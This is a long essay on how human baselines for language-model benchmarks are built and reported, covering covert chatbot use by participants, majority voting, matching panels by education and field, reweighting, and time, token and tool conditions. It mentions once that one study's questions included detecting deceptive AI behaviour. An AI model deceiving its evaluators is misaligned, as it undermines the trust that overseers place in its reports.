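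The whole increase came from dropping the questions that people missed, not from people getting better at the test. Accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 questions left after this first filter. The filter makes sense for a benchmark of questions that people can solve, but the 90.8% was calculated from the same answers used to select the questions, so a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower.

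### Participants who ask a chatbot

Unlike carelessness, which lowers a baseline, cheating usually raises it. Tihanyi and colleagues told their 30 volunteers to take the cybersecurity test without help. Two people with no experience in the field scored 87.5% and 83.75%, about as high as the best experts. Their mistakes revealed the cheating, since 92% of their wrong answers matched those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They confirmed they had used it, and Tihanyi and colleagues excluded them.

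The individual scores show how much this mattered. The nine remaining beginners averaged 47%. With the two cheats included, the average would have been 54%. (The published average for the 19 experienced participants, 72%, looks like a slip, because their listed scores average 75%.)

The two were easy to spot because beginners do not normally score like experts. Six experienced participants also scored 83.75% or more, and nobody had reason to doubt them. If one of the experienced participants had used a chatbot to raise their score from 70% to 85%, nobody could have told from the score alone.

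The general effect is simple to calculate. If a share *c* of the panel copies a chatbot's answers, then

measured baseline = (1 − *c*) × honest average + *c* × chatbot's score

Suppose that honest participants average 60% and the chatbot scores 90%. If 8% of the panel secretly use the chatbot, the human baseline rises to 62.4%. If 30% do, it rises to 69%, and the chatbot's measured lead shrinks from 30 points to 21. Covert use always pulls the human score towards the chatbot's, so it makes a model's lead over people look smaller, and it would do the same to people's lead over a weak model.

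Estimates of how many online survey participants use AI to answer range from under 1% to over 80%, partly because they count different things. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted, and flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants also shared closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

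A much larger study found far less AI use outside MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The study was mainly about programs that fill in surveys by themselves, not people who read the questions and ask ChatGPT for help, so these figures do not contradict the 8%. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outsiders cannot test, as the political scientist Sean Westwood pointed out.

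A high estimate for Prolific comes from *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), which describes a study with no bot protection in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text. That is an upper bound on AI use, because people also copy text for other reasons. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put AI use at around 30% when crowdworkers had to summarise a text. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that a third of online participants told researchers they had used AI to answer survey questions.

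None of these studies measured cheating on a multiple-choice exam, and it is hard to say whether the rate would be higher or lower there. Clicking an option is less tedious than writing paragraphs, so people have less reason to use AI. But an exam has right answers, and people may cheat to look competent or earn a bonus.

There is also evidence that people who use AI for written answers do not use it for every question. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood the survey. The chatbots they tried all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. They suspect that some of these people answered the multiple-choice questions carelessly and used the chatbot only for the written ones. On a multiple-choice exam, such people would lower the baseline. The formula above therefore gives the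 effect of cheats who use AI on every question, which may be larger than the effect of typical cheats.

### What can be done about it

Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. In the 2023 summarising study, requests not to use AI and obstacles such as disabled copying and pasting cut estimated use by about half. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it, compared with four of 50 who were not asked, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance.

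When copy and paste was blocked on MTurk, fewer participants appeared to use AI (at least 27.5%, compared with 83.7% without the block), but 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Some people may have given up trying when the block kept them from using a chatbot.

Hidden text can catch participants who paste whole questions into a chatbot. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) ended each open-ended question with an instruction, in small white text, to mention "Nexis", an AI tool that doesn't exist. People could not see the instruction, but a chatbot would receive it with the copied question. Nexis was also an option in a question about which AI tools participants had used, and choosing it showed that someone was not paying attention.

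Most of these methods need written answers. In May 2025, Prolific introduced a check for behavior such as pasting and switching between browser tabs while people answer open-ended questions. In February 2026, it added a bot check that covers every type of question but looks for automated participants. A person who photographs a multiple-choice question with a phone and clicks the option a chatbot suggests would leave very little evidence for either check to detect.

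Precautions also fail in practice. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who use crowdwork, and 44 of them had noticed AI-written answers in their own studies. Of these, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions when designing the study.

Supervision is more reliable for a closed-book exam. Secret chatbot use is difficult when people write by hand in a supervised room, as in the mock Thai bar exam. However, the panel will be smaller because it can only include people who can travel to the room.

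### Average or majority vote

After collecting the answers, researchers have to combine them into one figure. The average score shows how well a typical member of the panel does. A majority vote marks only the most popular answer to each question, which shows how well the panel would do as a committee.

The committee can score much higher. Suppose that five people answer a question with two options, that each of them is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The vote is correct if at least three of them are right:

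- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%

These add up to 83.7%. A model that scores 78% would be eight points above the average person on this panel and about six points below the panel's vote.

SuperGLUE used both methods, so its human scores are not comparable with each other. People scored 80% on WiC, where the score is an average, and 93.6% on RTE, where it comes from a vote of five. Voting alone could explain this gap, because five people who were each right 79% of the time would reach 93.6% by voting if their errors were independent. A vote of five could have raised the WiC score to as much as 94%, increasing people's lead over the best model, which scored 77.7%, from 2.3 points to about 16.

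Real errors are rarely independent, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose everyone answers half of the questions correctly and has a 40% chance on each of the rest. The average is still 70%, but the vote is now correct on 32% of the difficult half, so the committee scores 66%, worse than its average member. On a subject exam, where a common misconception can lead most people to the same wrong option, voting may improve the score much less than in the simple calculation.

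The participants' average score is usually the better baseline when a model answers each question once and the claim is about individual people. A vote among participants is appropriate for a claim about what people can achieve together. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every participant's answers, which lets readers calculate both.

### What published reports disclose

Readers often cannot find out how a human baseline was made. Kang and colleagues examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on questions about images. Of these reports, 49 have a human baseline and 47 give a score for it. Of the 49, 28 omit the number of participants and only one gives a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that the human tests may have been careful even where the write-up is not. The audit covers only image benchmarks, so the figures may differ for text-based exams.

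STREAM is one attempt to improve how developers report human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who use one to report at least the number of people, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also explain how they recruited and motivated the participants, how uncertain the scores are, how the human test differed from the model's, and how long people spent on a typical question. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard rates only the reporting, so a developer could get full credit for describing a poor panel honestly.

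*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three model reports from spring 2025, which predate it. OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 gave human scores for a test of practical virology. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models.

Reed and colleagues then added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's results on six tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the others, which is much more informative than knowing that it beat its predecessors. But the virology comparison was uneven, because Gemini had to pick one correct answer to each question, while the experts had to find all of them. This can make a large difference. On two versions of the test with slightly different questions,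 o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find them all.

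## Matching test-takers by education and expertise

A carefully run panel still gives a misleading human baseline if its members know much more or much less than the reference group. McCaslin and colleagues point out that some reports on new models describe scores as "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were. Studies that describe their participants usually start with their education.

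### Why researchers sort people by education

Education is easy to ask about because one question covers it, nearly everyone can answer, and the categories are much the same whether the exam is about medicine or network security. Researchers can also verify education by asking for a certificate, whereas they can check what someone knows only by testing them.

People with the same level of education can otherwise have little in common. A degree holder, meaning anyone who has completed a post-secondary degree in any field, could be a microbiologist or a historian, and the two would perform very differently on a microbiology exam. Degree holders can also differ in how recently they graduated, whether they have worked in the field since, and how well they read the language of the exam. A domain expert, meaning someone with advanced training or working experience in the exam's field, is closer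 to what most readers understand by "human expert", but experts are harder to find and define.

Some researchers ignore credentials and select people by their scores. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* dropped everyone who scored below chance on the questions whose answer depends on context, then kept the higher-scoring half of the rest. The 20 people who remained, 18 crowdworkers and two students, averaged 78.5% over the whole test, compared with 94.5% for the best model, Kimi K3. This method can find capable people who lack the relevant qualifications. But the resulting baseline describes people who did well on this test, and no one could recruit the same kind of group again by asking about background. Some of the 20 also probably qualified partly by luck, which would have raised their average too, since the same answers were used to select and score them.

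### The language of the test

Grouping test-takers by education can miss a lot, as the norms for one English vocabulary test show. *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test* (Klein and Kovacs, 2024) compared two chatbots with 9,093 people who had reported their highest level of education and whether English was their native language. Each question lists nine words, and the test-taker picks the two closest in meaning. The test is adaptive, so a right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.

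The norms are in standard deviations from the average of all 9,093 people, so zero is average and 1 is well above it.

| Education | Non-native speakers | Native speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending elementary school | −0.56 | −0.10 | 0.46 |
| Completed elementary school | −0.18 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| High school | −0.09 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| College diploma | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| University diploma | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
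| Doctorate or equivalent | 0.20 | 1.23 | 1.03 |

Scores rise with education in both columns, but native speakers who had completed only elementary school still averaged higher (0.41) than non-native speakers with doctorates (0.20). The gap between native and non-native speakers with doctorates (1.03) is larger than the gap between native speakers with doctorates and native speakers who had completed only elementary school (0.82).

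The exact figures may not be reliable because the sample does not represent any population, people reported their own education, and the article does not give the size of each group. The average for doctorates could come from a few dozen people or several hundred. "Completed elementary school" may also include teenagers who were still in secondary school and later went to university. But native speakers scored higher at all six levels, which would be surprising if the gap were due only to who happened to take the test.

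The choice of comparison group also changes how impressive the chatbots look. Over three sessions each, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and Bing (running on GPT-4) scored between 1.40 and 1.71, with an average of about 1.59. Klein and Kovacs report that the chatbots outperformed about 95% of humans, but that means 95% of the people in this sample, whose average score was zero. Native English speakers who had finished elementary school averaged well above zero at every level of education, so the sample must have included a great many non-native speakers or young children.

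The result against people with doctorates depends almost entirely on whether they are native speakers. If scores within each group follow a bell curve and spread as widely as in the whole sample, a score of 1.59 is higher than those of about 92% of the non-native speakers with doctorates but only about 64% of the native speakers. A study that recruited "people with PhDs" online without asking about their first language could have produced either figure or anything in between.

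A vocabulary test is an extreme case because it tests only knowledge of the language. On a subject exam, a non-native speaker with the right training should lose far fewer marks, though long case descriptions and options that differ by a word could still lead to some mistakes. Researchers can record first language by adding one question to the form. They can also translate the exam, as Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026) did in *Large language models in radiology exams*. They gave 18 radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) 100 questions in Turkish and gave four models the same questions in English. The difference in language probably did not favour either side much, because the two models that also answered in Turkish scored within one point of their English results.

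### Students, practitioners and trainees

The same radiology study shows how much scores can differ among people with the same degree. All 18 residents were doctors in the same specialty, but the first-years answered 58.7% of the questions correctly, the second-years 66.0% and the third-years 75.8%. The published counts of answers imply groups of seven, three and eight people. Reporting only the overall average of 67.5% as the score of "radiology residents" would have hidden the 17-point difference between first- and third-years.

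Leaving out year of training would not have changed the result here, because the models scored between 84% and about 90%, ahead of even the third-years. Year of training matters when a model's score falls between the groups. In an earlier study cited by Atlanoğlu and Gedik, GPT-4 placed between first- and second-year residents on an American radiology exam, so whether it beat "radiology residents" depended on which residents were tested.

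More experience does not always mean a higher score. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tested knowledge of the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power plants and factory lines. Seven PhD students and seven professionals with two to ten years of experience in cybersecurity and threat intelligence answered 75 questions. The students averaged 77.3% and the professionals 72.2%.

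With only seven people in each group, a gap of five points, or about four questions, may well be due to chance. If it is real, the way the questions were written could plausibly explain it. Bhusal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them from public reference material, such as a catalogue of known attack techniques, and Master's and PhD students then checked them. Two of the three question sets test recall of the reference pages. In the third, people read a description of a software flaw and judge whether a statement about it is true. PhD students routinely read closely and recall definitions, whereas working analysts can look up the catalogue when necessary and spend more time on problems that the test leaves out, so they may score lower even if they are better at the job.

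A model can therefore outperform one group of people and still lose to a supposedly less expert group. A model that scored 75% on these questions would outperform the working professionals but lose to the students. Bhusal and colleagues write that the models outperformed people on all three sets. This is true of most of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, and the best scored about 88% to 90% on each set. But the smallest, Mistral-7B, scored 64.2% on the reading questions, where people averaged 68%.

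Education may hardly matter on tests that depend less on what people have studied. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested skills such as judging one's own confidence, working out what other people believe and recognising social cues in *AwarenessBench*. They recruited three groups of 12 people and gave each person up to five hours to answer 153 questions. Information technology engineers with at least a bachelor's degree scored 66.7 out of 100, ahead of PhD students at 65.8 and high-school students at 62.7.

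The top and bottom groups differ by only four points, partly because of the scoring. After a pilot test, Li and colleagues fixed the human score at 100% for two of the 13 skills compared, so the groups could not differ on those. Even so, the gap is small compared with the 17 points between first- and third-year radiology residents, whose backgrounds were far more similar. A few years of relevant training made more difference to radiology scores than the step from high school to a PhD programme made to scores in Li and colleagues' study.

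The small gap still affects the main conclusion. The best model scored 66.8, about four points above the high-school students and 0.1 above the engineers. Li and colleagues conclude that the best model surpasses human averages overall, but calling its result against the engineers a tie would be safer. The median model scored 57.9, below all three groups.

### Matching people to questions by field

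Sorting people by education level does not account for differences in field, such as when a historian takes a microbiology exam. Splitting them by field can help even among students at a similar stage. *Can Large Language Models Bridge the Gap in Environmental Knowledge?*, a 2025 comparison of chatbots with 46 university students, separated environmental students from the rest and found that the environmental group did better in ecology. The split did not affect the overall result, because the models averaged 26.7 points on the main test and the students averaged 13.2.

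Benchmarks that cover a whole science need to match test-takers by subfield, since even a biology professor may know little about most of biology. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) built *SciPredict* from 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question includes a description of the experiment's set-up. They divided the questions into 33 subdomains, such as catalysis or neuroscience, and gave each person questions from subdomains that matched their expertise. None of these people had helped write the benchmark, and 74.4% held doctorates.

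The human test-takers got about 20% of the questions right, while the models scored between 14% and 26%. Sehwag and colleagues say that people answered questions "within their area of active research expertise", but their list of specialties for each subject suggests that the match was often looser. It includes zoology for quantum and atomic physics, chemical engineering for neuroscience, and digital technologies in education for organic chemistry. Some of these entries may be mistakes or refer to people with training in two fields. Even so, the panel was probably too small for a close match. The published percentages are consistent with a panel of 39 people, seven of them physicists, and physics alone has nine subdomains.

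A loose match probably makes the human baseline too low and so overstates the models' advantage, though it is hard to say by how much. The best model led by about six points, and better-matched experts might have closed that gap. But these questions are difficult because nobody knows the result of a new experiment in advance, and specialist knowledge is only of limited help in predicting it. People were right about 80% of the time on questions they thought they could answer without running the experiment, and about 5% of the time on questions they thought were impossible to answer that way. In BrainBench, the neuroscience test, selecting people by self-rated expertise raised the human score only slightly.

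SecureBio, which builds tests of biological knowledge, matches questions to experts more closely by giving each expert questions tailored to their own work. Its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about laboratory problems, and a question can have several correct options. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, gives a median score of 33% for expert biologists on the questions relevant to their expertise. Meta's model scored about the same on the test. For SecureBio's newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a threshold of 31%, which is higher than experts' median score on their tailored questions.

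These are low scores for specialists in their own fields, so the questions must be very hard. They are also easy to misread, because they do not show what one biologist would score on the whole test. Suppose that a test covers five specialties equally, and that a specialist gets 35% of the questions right in their own specialty and 15% in each of the others. The tailored baseline is 35%. A single specialist who took the whole test would score

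(35% + 4 × 15%) / 5 = 19%

A model that scores 25% on the whole test would outscore any one of these biologists across the five specialties, but its answers would be worse, on average, than those of the right specialist for each question. The 19% is the relevant baseline for someone choosing between the model and a nearby colleague, unless that colleague works on exactly that problem. For someone who could call any specialist in the building, the relevant baseline is 35%.

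Giving everyone the same questions avoids this ambiguity, but then most people have to answer outside their specialty. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (2024) describes a panel of seven experts, with specialties from parasite immunology to epidemics such as Ebola. All seven answered the same 52 short-answer questions and then 153 multiple-choice ones, naming the most likely disease each time. Scores from a panel like this measure how individual experts do on a broad test, which is also what the model takes.

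Even when questions are tailored to each expert's field, the human and model scores must cover the same material, which they may not if the model skips questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which virologists wrote and reviewed, has 279 questions on practical laboratory work, but 172 need an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results only for the other 107 and warns against treating them as a score on the full test. A human baseline from all 279 questions would be the wrong comparison for that result, even if the questions closely matched the experts' fields.

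### Reweighting a mixed panel

A panel's mix of people often differs from that of the reference group. Researchers can correct for this statistically if they have recorded each person's education.

In an invented example, 50 people take a biology exam. The 40 without a degree average 50%, and the ten degree holders average 75%, so the average for the whole panel is 55%. Only 20% of this panel hold degrees. If 40% of the reference group do, the degree holders should count for more:

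reweighted average = (share without a degree × their average) + (share with a degree × their average)

= 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 60%

A language model scores 60% on the same exam.

| Human baseline | Average | Model (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without a degree | 50% | 10 points above |
| Whole panel, as recruited | 55% | 5 points above |
| Population in which 40% hold degrees | 60% | level |
| Degree holders only | 75% | 15 points below |

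The model can be ahead of people, level with them or well behind, depending on the share of degree holders, even though no one's answers have changed. In this example, the formula gives a tie when that share is (model's score − 50) / 25, so a model that scored 65% would be ahead in any population where fewer than 60% of people hold degrees.

Reweighting makes the result depend more on the smaller group. In the original average, each person counts for 2%. After reweighting, each of the ten degree holders counts for 4% and each of the other 40 for 1.5%. If one degree holder guesses every answer and scores 25% instead of 75%, the original average falls by one point and the reweighted average by two. With only three degree holders on the panel, each would count for more than 13%, and it would be better to recruit more of them than to rely on the reweighted average.

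Weighting cannot make up for groups that are missing from the sample. Atlanoğlu and Gedik's residents were all in their first three years, so their scores could be reweighted to describe a hospital with more beginners, but not to estimate how a qualified radiologist would do. Weighting also assumes that the degree holders on the panel resemble those outside it, which may not be true of graduates who answer exam questions online for a few pounds.

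The degree holders may themselves be a mixed group. Suppose four of the ten studied biology and averaged 90%, while the other six studied something else and averaged 65%. Their overall average is still 75%. A model that scores 80% would beat the average degree holder but score ten points below the biology graduates. Researchers who recorded only whether each person had a degree could not discover this from their data. If they had also asked about field and first language, they could report the groups separately, although a panel of 50 might include only two or three native speakers with a biology degree.

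### Which group to compare with

The right reference group depends on the claim. A comparison with the general public suits claims about broad ability, or about whether a model knows more than the person using it. Representative samples exist for some tests of general knowledge. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), for example, compares its results with those of 1,134 people chosen to represent the German population. A general sample may still have an educational minimum. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes one because practical situations require abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and sharpen through formal education.

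The general public is a low baseline for a professional exam. A model could score well above the crowdworkers who took MMLU and still fail a licensing exam. Outscoring the public supports the claim that the model knows more about the subject than most people do, but doesn't show how it compares with professionals. The comparison is still useful if most people would otherwise have to rely on their own knowledge.

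Degree holders in general make a stronger comparison, and researchers can find them quickly for almost any subject. They are used to exams and mostly read well, so a low score is more likely to reflect missing knowledge than trouble with the format. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a similar standard, defining artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". That makes sense for a definition that covers many abilities at once. For an exam in one subject, most graduates have studied something else, so a model that beats them has shown that it knows more about the subject than an educated outsider. Calling this "graduate level" would be misleading, because readers would assume that the graduates had studied the subject. (A model that loses to this group raises different questions, which a later section takes up.)

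People with a degree in the field are usually the fairest comparison group for an exam based on a university course, because they have learned the material it covers. If the model outscores them, that supports the claim that it knows the taught material better than graduates do. The report should also give the year of graduation, because "biology graduates" could mean final-year students who have just revised or people who took the course ten years ago, and the students would probably score higher.

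Claims about professionals require testing practising experts. Some tests leave little alternative, such as *Soohak*, whose research-level problems few people without advanced training could attempt. Experts are expensive, and panels of them tend to be small and drawn from a few workplaces, so conclusions should cover only the people tested. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of decisions about industrial maintenance, is a good example. Seven of its 29 language models scored higher than the best of nine people, but the paper concludes only that they exceed "the level of working practitioners represented in our panel".

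Practising experts are not always the hardest group to beat, as the cybersecurity professionals showed. Recent students may do better on an exam made up of textbook questions, so a study that tests only practitioners could make a model look better than it would against undergraduates revising for their finals. Giving both groups the same questions would show which group scores higher and whether the exam tests what people learn at work or mainly what they learn for exams.

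## Giving people and models comparable test conditions

Even a well-chosen panel can produce a misleading baseline if people take the exam under different conditions from the model. Less time, clearer instructions, a search engine or a stricter marker can each change their scores. Such differences don't always spoil the comparison, because a difference can explain one side's win only if it favoured that side. If people had more help than the model and the model still won, the help cannot explain the win.

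### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised, which suggests that watching them drop toys is a poor way to find out what they know.

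Exam scores can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who does well only by cheating and a knowledgeable student who fails because of nerves. They argue that researchers readily suspect that a model with good scores lacks competence, but rarely consider that a model with bad scores might be competent.

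### Instructions, examples and practice

Millière and Rathkopf's main example concerns English grammar. In the sentence "The keys that the man beside the cars holds are rusty", "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the nouns in between. A 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested zero-shot, meaning without explanation or examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

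A few examples are not nearly enough to teach a model English grammar. They more likely showed it what the task was, which people had already learned in their training. That imbalance favoured people, so their better performance in the original comparison was weak evidence that they knew more grammar.

The effect is probably smaller on an ordinary multiple-choice exam, because most people and recent models can handle that format. Unusual formats are riskier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Such a model may be unable to answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it can do the task.

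A tailored prompt with worked examples, like the one that helped GPT-4 on the bar exam, also gives the model an advantage unless people get similar coaching. Practice helps exam cohorts more than recruited panels, who rarely have time to prepare. It may help models most, since their training data can include many exam questions.

### Clock time, tokens and fatigue

Time limits lower people's scores more than models'. Each of the five teams that took *Soohak*'s mathematics test had five members and a nominal four and a half hours for 79 problems, or about 17 minutes of one person's time per problem. The best team, made up of mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, attempted only 38 problems and solved 30, so it scored 38% overall but 79% on the problems it attempted. It presumably chose problems that looked manageable, so it would not have solved 79% of the rest, but more time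 would almost certainly have raised its score. The team of researchers with doctorates scored below the best undergraduates. The organisers think this was partly because the time limit favoured the short solutions that contest training teaches.

A model's limit is usually a number of tokens, the pieces of words that it reads and writes. Models that reason before answering use tokens to do so, so a low limit can cut their reasoning short. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 18.5% of the problems in *Soohak*'s hardest subset within three attempts. It solved 26.5% at a higher setting, and 29.7% when the token limit was also five times as large. Millière and Rathkopf compare a limit on reasoning to asking a student to solve in their head a problem they could easily solve with pen and paper.

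Nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to an hour of human work, and *Soohak* warns that token limits and time limits are not directly comparable. Giving people and models the same number of minutes would not solve the problem, because faster hardware lets a model do more in that time without giving it more knowledge. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) gives a model one token allowance for a whole contest and shows the amount in the prompt, so the model has to divide its effort between problems, as people do in an exam with a single time limit.

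Readers often cannot tell what limits a model was tested under. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined about 60 published sources of results, including some for programming tasks that can take hours. It found no stated token budget in 69% of cases and no stated time limit in 77%.

Fatigue also favours models. People slow down and lose concentration over several hours, while a model that gets each question in a new conversation answers the last one as well as the first. *Soohak* reports that people tended to avoid long problems full of notation, even when these were not especially difficult, whereas models put in similar effort whatever the length. Shorter sessions help, and giving each person the questions in a different order stops tiredness from always lowering scores on the same ones.

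### One attempt or several

People normally answer each question once, but researchers often run a model several times and then have to decide what counts as success. Suppose a test-taker has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over four attempts:

- Chance that at least one is right: 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99.2%
- Chance that all four are right: 0.7⁴ = 24.0%

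When a model answers each question several times, the same ability can look almost perfect or rather poor depending on how the answers are scored. If people had only one try, giving the model credit when any of its answers is right favours the model, while requiring all of them to be right favours people.

Pooling the five teams in *Soohak* gives people the advantage of several attempts. The best team solved 38% of the problems, and the five together solved 50.6%. Gemini-3-Pro had one attempt at each problem and scored 60.8%. Pooling several attempts by the model would have made the comparison more even and probably increased its lead. On *Soohak*'s hardest subset, counting a problem as solved if any of three attempts was right raised Gemini-3-Pro's score from 30.4% to 44.1%.

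The number of attempts therefore cannot explain why Gemini-3-Pro beat the teams, but the time limit might. The model solved more problems in one attempt than five teams combined solved in four and a half hours. Given a week, the teams might have overtaken it.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, the number of attempts could mislead readers in the other direction. Its easy questions come in groups of four closely related versions. Its main reliability measure requires a model to answer all four versions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% on this measure. A reader might compare that figure with people's score of 90.8% and conclude that people are more reliable.

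The 90.8%, however, comes from people who answered one version of each question once. Nobody gave people the models' test, which required getting all 16 answers in a group right. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would do that only about 21% of the time. The true human figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions. The models' mistakes clearly do, since a model that was right 97% of the time with independent errors would succeed on only 61% of the groups.

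*Humanity's First Exam* attributes all 50 wrong answers behind the 90.8% score to human error rather than unclear questions. Excusing such errors as slips while treating a model's errors as ignorance would be a double standard, one that *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes in research on grammar. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. A measured human baseline helps prevent this because it includes people's slips as well as the gaps in their knowledge.

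### Books, the web and AI tools

A closed-book exam tests what people can remember and work out for themselves, while an open-book exam also tests how well they find and use information. Some recent studies also let people use AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) allowed it with restrictions, and *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) allowed it without restrictions.

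| Study | What people could use | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam* | pen and paper or a plain scratchpad | no fixed limit |
| *Soohak* | the web and software, but no AI | 4.5 hours for 79 problems, in teams of five |
| Xu and colleagues | the web and AI, but not AI alone | up to 10 minutes suggested per question |
| Patel and colleagues | anything, including AI | five hours for 20 questions |

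If only one side can use reference material, that side has an advantage. *Humanity's First Exam* matched conditions closely by allowing neither people nor models to use search or code. It even banned people from using calculators and word counters.

Xu and colleagues recruited 424 people on Prolific, from a pool with experience in evaluating AI, and kept 420 after attention checks. Participants answered about 18 questions each, at around three minutes per question. The questions came from existing benchmarks and covered specialist and factual knowledge, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. Participants could search the web and consult AI tools, but the researchers told them not to rely on AI alone and disabled copying and pasting. The researchers nevertheless call this condition "unassisted", to distinguish it from later rounds in which participants saw a model's suggestions.

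On the main set of questions, people averaged 43.5% individually and scored 49.9% by majority vote. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 68.9% by a vote among 20 of its own answers. The 19-point gap between the two votes arose partly because Xu and colleagues looked for datasets on which AI does much better than ordinary people.

The human score does not measure what people know without help, because an answer could have come from memory, a website or a chatbot. Covert AI use causes the same problem in panels that forbid it. The score also does not measure the best people can do with AI. Someone who had retyped every question into GPT-5-mini and accepted its answers would probably have scored well above 50%, so participants evidently used AI sparingly or gained little from it.

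A later round supports this. Other participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions on which the model had low confidence. Individual accuracy on those questions was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% in the original group. The original baseline is best described as the performance of online workers who spend about three minutes on a question and choose how much help to look for, rather than as "unassisted" performance. That may be close to how many people now work.

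Patel and colleagues, at Meta, describe their baseline more openly, calling it a "centaur" baseline, meaning a person working with AI. Their 246 participants answered 20 questions each. The 195 participants they kept averaged 0.13 on an ability scale where the models spanned roughly three points, placing them near the middle of the models. The best 15 participants together reached 1.73, higher than any model working alone.

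The typical participant with AI therefore did worse than the best models alone. Patel and colleagues suggest that 15 minutes per question was too short for most people to consult a model, check its answer and improve it. They cannot tell whether the top participants added their own reasoning or were just good at choosing among several AI answers. Luck probably helped the top group too, since they selected its members based on only about 15 answers each. They treat the result as a pilot and do not claim that people with AI generally beat AI alone.

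Unlimited help suits *GIM* because its questions mainly test reasoning with information that anyone can look up. On a subject exam, unlimited help would remove much of what the exam is supposed to test. A centaur baseline on such an exam would measure how well people can work with a model, and it would rise whenever a better model came out.

### Who marks the answers

The choice of marker matters little for short answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a person marked the human answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, marked the models' answers. Only about 3% of the model answers marked wrong were arguably right when checked, so using different markers is unlikely to have affected the comparison much.

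Essays are harder to mark consistently, as the bar exams showed. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, including 2,841 open questions. Language models mark the answers by comparing them with a professor's solution. Fan and colleagues also had people answer some of the open questions, but concluded that comparing their scores with those of the models being tested would not be appropriate.

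One reason was that law students write under strict time limits and learn to be concise, while models can write at length. The models had token limits, but Fan and colleagues considered these sufficient for complete answers. The marking instructions suggest giving credit in proportion to the points covered, so a short answer that leaves out an obvious step may lose marks that a longer one would get.

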